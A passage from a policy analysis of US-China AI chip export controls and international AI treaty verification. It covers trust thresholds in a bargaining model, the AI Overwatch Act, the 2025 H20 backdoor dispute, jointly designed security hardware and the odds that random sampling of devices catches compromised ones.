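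Aarne and Petrie acknowledge other simplifications. Most governments would rather lose to a rival than see both countries destroyed, so defeat should be worth more than 0. Valuing it at 0.3 would lower the threshold in the main example from 0.74 to 0.68. The model also treats defection as all or nothing, but a real government might refuse a single inspection, or study how to defeat the devices without actually doing so. Even if an agreement would be stable, the two sides may never reach it, because racing is also stable when each expects the other to race.

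### Whether China could rely on American promises

A treaty could also fail because the two sides have to act at different times. Suppose the rival in the illustrative model lets inspectors in first, in return for a promise that the controlling state will open its own data centres later. Until then, the inspections lower the rival's payoff by 6 and the controls lower it by 3, with no benefit in return, so its payoff is −9. The controlling state has a payoff of 15 from the rival's verified restraint and its own controls, which would fall to 9 if it kept its promise.

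The rival can work this out before it agrees to anything. If it puts the chance that the controlling state will keep its promise at q, and the controls continue either way, going first is better than the present −3 only if:

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−9) > −3

This requires q to be above 60 per cent. If the controlling state also promised to lift the controls, the threshold would fall to about 46 per cent. But keeping both promises would leave the controlling state with 4 instead of 15, so the rival would have more reason to doubt that it would keep them.

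China could easily estimate that q is low. A president can promise domestic checks, but a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the checks would probably need a law passed by both chambers. Congress is now considering a bill whose drafters deliberately excluded American data centres. The last federal duty to report large domestic clusters lasted 15 months. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

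Chinese officials might also cite Iran, which in 2015 accepted strict nuclear limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits when President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. American negotiators would have their own grievance about the trade deal signed in January 2020, in which China agreed to buy large amounts of American exports over two years. It bought less than 60 per cent of the agreed total.

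### The AI Overwatch Act

Controls are easiest to trade when the president can lift them alone. The Trump administration banned sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In November 2025, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, and in exchange China suspended new restrictions on rare-earth exports for the same period. Khawam contrasts this flexibility with the long-standing American position that national-security controls are not open to negotiation.

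The AI Overwatch Act would remove much of that freedom. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, offered it in June 2026 as an amendment to the House defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, also a Republican, got it included in the Senate's version, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

Mast's amendment would require BIS to refuse every licence to send a "restricted" chip to a company that is located or headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is there, and it provides no waiver. A data-centre chip is restricted if it has at least 21,000 points of processing performance (an H100 has about 15,800). A chip that first went on the market after 1 January 2026 is restricted at 4,800 points, which would stop Nvidia from designing new products to fall just below the higher limit. Chips with very high performance for their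 size are also restricted.

Less powerful chips such as the H200 could still go to China, but only after BIS had given Congress 30 days' notice and a set of certifications, including one that the sale would not harm the American lead in "total nationally-installed processing power capacity". On a strict reading, this could rule out any large sale. If the United States had 700 units of computing power and China had 100, selling China another 20 would cut the American lead from seven times China's capacity to less than six. A treaty that rewarded China with chips would also shrink the lead.

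Congress could try to block one of these sales with a joint resolution, which the president could veto. Khawam notes that members have introduced about 300 resolutions under the similar procedure for arms sales, but none has stopped a sale. The outright ban on restricted chips is therefore a much bigger obstacle to a bargain.

BIS could not change the performance thresholds until 24 months after the Commerce Secretary sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". If Congress received the strategy in March 2027, the thresholds would stay fixed until March 2029, after Trump's term ends. The version now going into the defence bill may be less rigid. Faisal says its ban would last "at least 18 months", which would mean until the end of June 2028 or later if the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026. The June text sets no such period.

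A ban written into law can help a negotiator as well as hinder one. American officials could tell China that Congress will lift it only in return for something substantial, such as inspections of Chinese data centres. This works only if China believes Congress might agree. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), so the ban would probably survive a change of majority. At the 3 December hearing, Tim Scott said the door on advanced chips for China must be locked and "the key must be thrown away", Mollman reports.

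A law Congress passed in 1974 shows how long such restrictions can last. It denied normal trade terms to the Soviet Union and other communist countries that restricted emigration. Russia had largely removed its restrictions by the early 1990s, but Congress did not repeal the provision for Russia until December 2012. Presidents had used waivers in the meantime, but Mast's amendment would not allow them for restricted chips.

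### Making reciprocity conditional

A law's durability would be useful if the law applied to American data centres. Congress could add a clause to the Chip Security Act requiring Commerce to extend the checks to domestic chips within, say, 180 days of China accepting them. China would then not have to trust a future president to propose the checks or a future Congress to pass them. The Tariff Act of 1890 is a precedent. It required the president to impose duties on sugar, coffee and some other goods from countries whose own tariffs he found unfair, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Field v. Clark* (1892).

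A lot would depend on who decided that China had accepted the checks. If an American official had to certify it, an unwilling administration could keep finding faults in China's compliance. An event both sides could observe, such as the arrival of international inspectors at the first Chinese site, would be harder to dispute. The clause would also have to cover what American chips were computing, since China would learn little from their location alone. A later Congress could still repeal the clause, though only by a public vote.

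Another part of the AI Overwatch Act might provide a starting point. It would let "trusted" American companies send advanced chips to most countries without the usual licences, provided that they kept no more than half of their computing power abroad and either underwent an annual audit or made an attestation. To show that it met the limit, a company would have to count its chips at home as well, which could give Commerce a rough figure for the domestic computing power of the largest cloud companies. The figure would be far from what a treaty needs, because a signed statement from the company might be enough.

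The United States and China could each open a few data centres as pilot sites on the same day. If the first round covered a tenth of each side's computing power, a government whose partner backed out would lose roughly 0.6 instead of 6 in the illustrative model, and could close its own sites again. If the round went well, both could add more sites.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried something similar with nuclear tests. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured the force of an American explosion in Nevada, and four weeks later American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. A treaty limiting the size of such tests had gone unratified since 1974, partly because of American doubts about verification. It took effect in 1990 with new inspection rules. This is encouraging, but a nuclear test is a single event that instruments can measure, whereas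 inspecting a few open data centres reveals nothing about the closed ones. Each government would also choose its least sensitive sites. A pilot would therefore test equipment and procedures much better than it would test compliance.

If the controls had an end date, the United States would give up less in a swap, because an advantage that ends in 2028 is worth less than a permanent one. The president also wouldn't have to persuade Congress to repeal the ban. But China would have a reason to wait, since signing early would spare it only the remaining months of restrictions. Congress could avoid this by letting the ban expire only for countries that had accepted inspections. Domestic checks should last as long as the treaty does, or China would face uncertainty at every renewal.

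A trigger clause combined with pilot sites looks the most workable of these options. The clause would commit Congress before China had to act, and the pilots would limit each side's losses in the first months, before either had seen how the other behaved. Neither the Chip Security Act nor the AI Overwatch Act contained such a clause in June 2026.

### The 2026 talks

Trump and Xi met twice in the autumn of 2026 while American chip controls were in force. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI by November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also promised faster work on military crisis communications, extended a trade truce by two months and planned a second meeting in Shenzhen. Stan reports that the White House did not explain what would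 count as an AI incident.

On 16 November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, BIS announced its rule on remote access to chips. The meeting went ahead and led to the understanding on military decisions that Bessent announced. This is good evidence that new controls need not end talks with China, but much weaker evidence that they lead China to negotiate. The two governments had already arranged the Shenzhen meeting and the AI dialogue in September, so the November rule cannot have caused either.

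Earlier controls might have given China a reason to talk, but so did many other issues. The September agenda included tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, the supply of rare earths and Iran's nuclear programme. The United States had also both loosened and tightened its chip policy that year. In January BIS had made it easier to sell the H200 to China by reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Contacts continued after both that change and the November rule, so their timing cannot show which policy helped.

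Trump also had limited room to offer chips in return for Chinese concessions. During Xi's September visit, Senate Democrats held a news conference to pressure Trump over his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Republicans such as Banks and Mast were already sponsoring a ban, so an offer would have met opposition from both parties.

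The agreements set up an incident channel and a regular dialogue, which do not require either side to admit inspectors or give up any controls. Both governments might therefore have wanted them even if the United States had never restricted chips. A Chinese offer to open data centres to inspectors in exchange for chips would be far better evidence of US leverage, but neither government announced one after either summit.

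## How one-sided controls affect trust and the use of American chips

A government may reject the American chip mechanisms because it does not want any foreigner to track its chips. It may accept tracking in principle but resent that the country doing the tracking has exempted itself. Or it may distrust hardware that its opponent designed, regardless of the rules. China could have all three objections, but equal treaty obligations would fully resolve only the one about the exemption.

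### What equal obligations would answer

Congress could answer the complaint that the checks are one-sided by requiring the same checks in the United States as abroad. An objection to tracking itself is harder to answer, because an equal rule would be just as intrusive. That rule would offer China evidence about American data centres in exchange, and Chinese leaders would have to decide whether the evidence was worth having. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval, which could cover location readings sent to BIS. A treaty could at least remove that legal obstacle, because China could approve an agreed set of readings in advance by joining.

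Equal obligations would do little to reduce China's distrust of Nvidia, because China would still fear backdoors in the Nvidia chips that both sides use. This fear has some basis. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened cipher machines to more than 100 governments.

American officials distrust Chinese hardware in the same way. The US telecoms regulator stopped approving new Huawei equipment in 2022, and Congress has paid small carriers to remove what they already had. A treaty that put Chinese security processors in American data centres would meet the same resistance.

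### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, the weaker chip designed for Chinese buyers. The US government had allowed H20 sales to resume only weeks earlier. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) also mentions American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions on exported chips. Huizenga had introduced the Chip Security Act that May, so the proposal was adding to suspicion of American chips before it had any legal force.

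The regulator's short statement did not describe any flaw that Chinese engineers had found. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is usually not a penalty under Chinese law. CTILS's *Experts* (2025) quotes Pan Helin, an adviser to China's industry ministry, who called the summons normal international practice and spoke of the backdoor only as a possibility. The regulator can go much further. In 2023, after a security review, it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the American memory maker Micron.

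Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control. Its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that built-in controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". Nvidia had a commercial interest in saying so, but the summons was some evidence that it was right.

Nvidia could not easily prove its denial was true, because showing regulators the designs would not prove that the finished chips matched them. A proposal in Congress to track chips in the United States too would not have settled the dispute, because the regulator could still have asked Nvidia the same questions.

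The blog post defended "optional software features, controlled by the user", which it distinguished from hardware controls. But Nvidia plans to require foreign neoclouds to use the monitoring software Fleet Intelligence. That plan gives Chinese officials a reason to doubt that optional features will stay optional, though it does not contradict the denial, since customers who install the software know it is there.

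### Chinese statements in 2026

In mid-July 2026, as Congress prepared to add the three chip bills to the defence bill, the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. Chow reported that its spokesman, Liu Chang, also demanded that Washington stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies".

On 12 November a journalist asked China's foreign ministry about reports that a Chinese university had bought H200 chips despite American controls. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said she did not know about the case but objected to "discriminatory lists of various kinds", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

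Two Chinese ministries responded on 17 November to BIS's rule on remote access. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it interfered with normal trade between China and other countries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents. It asked for consultation and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

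As reported, neither the 2025 summons nor any of these four statements includes a complaint that chips in the United States are exempt. Mao's remark about discrimination comes closest, but she was referring to American lists that single out Chinese institutions. Trade lawyers distinguish between treating one foreign country worse than another and treating foreigners worse than a country's own people. Chinese officials have complained about the first kind of unequal treatment, but the Chip Security Act's exclusion of chips in the United States is the second kind.

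Their silence is only weak evidence that they do not care about the exclusion. The embassy could have raised it, since Huizenga's June text was already public, but it was responding to three bills at once, and the remote-access rule contains no chip mechanism. A government that wants the controls lifted also gains little by asking the United States to apply them domestically too. It might well raise the exclusion once treaty talks began.

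Some Chinese scientists have discussed checks between states, though not in connection with the American bills. In September 2024, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University signed a statement with Western researchers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice. They called for research on privacy-preserving verification, which might eventually let states check one another's safety claims, including declarations of large training runs. The signatories did not speak for the Chinese government, and they did not say who would design the verification equipment.

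### American bans and Chinese limits

Nvidia has lost most of its Chinese business, for different reasons at different times. The Decoder reported that the American ban on the H20 in April 2025 cost Nvidia $2.5 billion in planned sales that quarter and made it write off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. The Chinese summons came three months later, so American policy caused this loss.

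Once Washington relented, Beijing resisted the sales instead. By August 2025 Chinese officials were sending companies notices that discouraged them from using the H20. The United States also eased restrictions on H200 exports, but The Daily Upside reported in May 2026 that Beijing was refusing to approve purchases and that Nvidia had earned nothing from them. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first H200s reached China that summer.

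Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The sales were about 2 per cent of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue for the quarter, which was $107.6 billion. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per chip, they would represent 80,000 chips.

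AsiaOne relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this stockpile nearly matches Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025. The United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. Chinese policy therefore seems to have been the main limit on H200 imports in 2026, while American law still kept out the newer Blackwell chips.

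Beijing's limits do not prove that it suspects a backdoor. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that the 2025 notices warned most strongly against using the H20 for government or national-security work, which fits that explanation fairly well. But Beijing let China's largest internet companies install 10,000 H200s each, which it probably would not have done if it thought the chip was a spying device. In May 2026 China also blocked a gaming chip that Nvidia had adapted for the Chinese market, a decision better explained by a desire to protect Chinese chipmakers than by fear of surveillance.

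Bargaining may also have played a part. Tilly Zhang, an analyst at Gavekal Dragonomics, said during the H20 dispute that Nvidia's chips were now "dispensable" for China and could easily be "put on the negotiating table", according to The Decoder's *China raises security concerns over Nvidia's H20 chips*.

Chinese buyers may also distrust American supply even if they trust the hardware. A company that lost access to the H20 and regained it within months had good reason to order from Huawei, even if it was certain that Nvidia's chips were safe. Inspecting data centres in Virginia would not change its mind, but a dependable promise of future supply might.

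No American law has yet required a mechanism on these chips, so a mandate cannot have caused the decline. A mandate could still add to the decline, because the June 2026 text would also apply to licensed sales to China. If that text became law, Beijing would have to decide whether to admit chips that Washington required to be traceable. Its decision would be better evidence of the effect of tracking than any available so far.

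### How substitution weakens the mechanisms

American mechanisms cover less of China's computing power as buyers there switch to Chinese chips. The research firm IDC put Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips at 34 per cent in the first half of 2026 and Huawei's at 28 per cent (TechNode, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier (China Money Network, *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls*, 2026). Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, the Chinese newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily reported.

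These figures imply a market of about 2 million chips in six months, and that Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than a year before while Huawei's shipments rose by roughly half that number. Other Chinese makers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, were growing too. Levi Li of the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES put Chinese chips at more than half of the market in July. But the counts don't measure computing power. Nvidia had barely started delivering the H200 in those months, so most of its 678,000 chips must have been other models.

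Suppose every Nvidia chip in IDC's count had carried a mechanism that could verify its work. About 1.3 million other chips would still have been outside the system. If each were a third as fast as an H100 and ran at 40 per cent of peak speed, 1 per cent of them could carry out a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about a week:

13,000 × ⅓ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

10²⁴ ÷ (1.7 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 590,000 seconds, or just under 7 days

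For now, American chips matter more than their market share suggests. Frontier training would be a treaty's main concern, and Nvidia still dominates it in China, according to the headline of Li (2026), *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. But laboratories could move their training to Huawei's chips, and they would have a reason to do so if only Nvidia's could be monitored under a treaty.

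Better Chinese chips would also change the terms of a deal. They would lower the value of the controls, which made a swap easier in the earlier bargaining model, but they would also make China less willing to offer concessions for the controls' removal. The United States could probably get more for lifting the controls while Chinese laboratories still prefer Nvidia chips.

The export mandate would also weaken if buyers outside China switched suppliers. A cloud company in Malaysia that bought Huawei chips instead would avoid the American checks. If Commerce responded by using the Chip Security Act's waiver, American chips there would go unchecked too.

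### Hardware that both sides could trust

Jointly reviewing an existing security processor, or designing a new one together, would reduce reliance on American designs. Aarne and Petrie doubt that ordinary commercial designs would be good enough, because chipmakers rush products to market and the security features may be hard to separate from the rest of a company's chip. They suggest starting from open-source projects such as OpenTitan, a security-chip design that anyone can inspect.

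Publishing a design would not remove all suspicion. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Dual_EC_DRBG is the stronger example. It relied on two published constants, and whoever chose them could have kept a secret that made its supposedly random numbers predictable. For DES, the NSA favoured a short key, which weakened the cipher, but its unexplained changes to another part of the standard strengthened it against an attack that academics discovered only around 1990. Requiring designers to justify every choice at the time would make real backdoors harder to hide and prevent some false alarms.

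Reviewers can check software and a processor's logical design after someone else has written them. The sealed case that protects the processor is harder to check, because the science of physical tamper protection is less mature. Aarne and Petrie therefore think the two sides may need to design the case together even if they adapt existing software.

If joint design proved impossible, the two sides could instead use the paired processors described earlier, which lock the device when their results differ. A third country could trust such a device without trusting either supplier, as long as it believed the two suppliers would not collude. But either side could deliberately lock the device by making its own processor give wrong answers, which would revive the Chinese regulator's fear of remote shut-off.

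Another option is for American engineers to design the sealed cases for chips in China, and for Chinese engineers to design those for chips in the United States. Each side would want a case that the other could not open without detection. This would work with Huawei's processors as well as Nvidia's, so switching from one to the other would not defeat it. Aarne and Petrie would not have each side design the processor inside the other's cases, because the designer might be able to restrict the other side's chips.

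*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a design for an AI chip's case in which tampering could make the chip destroy itself. If the case had a hidden trigger, its designer could ruin a rival's data centre. A case that only recorded tampering would be safer for the owner, but inspectors would have to visit regularly to look for damage.

### Testing one device in a thousand

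However good the design, a factory might secretly build something else. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras and foreign observers in the factories, with extensive testing of a random sample of finished devices, perhaps 1 in 1,000. If a share *p* of all devices goes for testing and *n* of them are compromised, the chance that the sample includes at least one compromised device is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 1,000 compromised devices, the probability that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Aarne and Petrie give the right formula and percentage, but their footnote mistakenly describes the formula as the probability that the sample includes none. The probability of including none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 37 per cent.

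| Compromised devices | Chance of selecting at least one, testing 1 in 1,000 | Chance of selecting at least one, testing 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 320 | 27% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | More than 99.9% |

About 320 H100s could reach a strict treaty's 10²⁴-operation limit in 90 days, so testing 1 in 1,000 devices would usually miss a dangerous number of compromised ones. It would also be nearly useless against a thief who needed only one compromised device to steal a model. Testing 1 in 100 would be much more effective but also more expensive. If inspectors tested 10,000 of a million devices and ruined every one they tested, the loss would be $300 million at $30,000 per device. They could save money by using the most destructive tests on only part of the sample.

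Inspectors may also select a compromised device but fail to recognise it. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed how to weaken a chip's random-number generator by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors, without changing the visible layout. If inspectors recognised only half of the compromised devices they tested, the chance of exposing a batch of 1,000 would fall from 63 to about 39 per cent.

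Random distribution would help more than the table suggests. Aarne and Petrie recommend giving each customer a random selection of devices, so that an attacker cannot direct a compromised batch to its own data centre. Suppose a laboratory buys 10,000 of a million devices and needs 320 compromised ones. To get that many on average, it would have to compromise 32,000 of the million, and inspectors would almost certainly select some of them.

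This protection works only if both countries buy from the same supply. If China made its own devices and used them all at home, every compromised one would end up in a Chinese data centre. The move to separate chip industries would therefore make device testing less effective and reduce the reach of American mechanisms.

### Checks outside the chip

Equipment outside the chip depends much less on who made the chip. Inspectors could put an optical splitter, a passive piece of glass, on the cable leaving a data centre. It would divide the light into two identical signals, one going to a computer built by the American side and the other to a computer built by the Chinese side. The inspectors' computer would record a fingerprint of each output, and the inspectors could later choose outputs at random for the operator to reproduce in a sealed room.

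If 1 per cent of the outputs came from forbidden work, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such output. Inspectors could repeat this every day without ruining any chips. The method suits a model that answers users all day better than it suits training, because a training run may send almost nothing out of the building until it ends, and reproducing part of it could occupy the whole data centre. An operator could also evade the checks by using an undeclared cable.

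The two sides could combine several methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six "layers" of verification, each a set of similar methods that could do the whole job without the others. Suppose three layers each missed a violation 20 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons. All three would miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

China could then tolerate some American-designed hardware in one layer if it trusted the other two, and the United States could do the same with Chinese hardware. A sealed case, a splitter and a human inspector may each catch violations that the others miss, but their failures would not be fully independent, because all three would miss an undeclared data centre.
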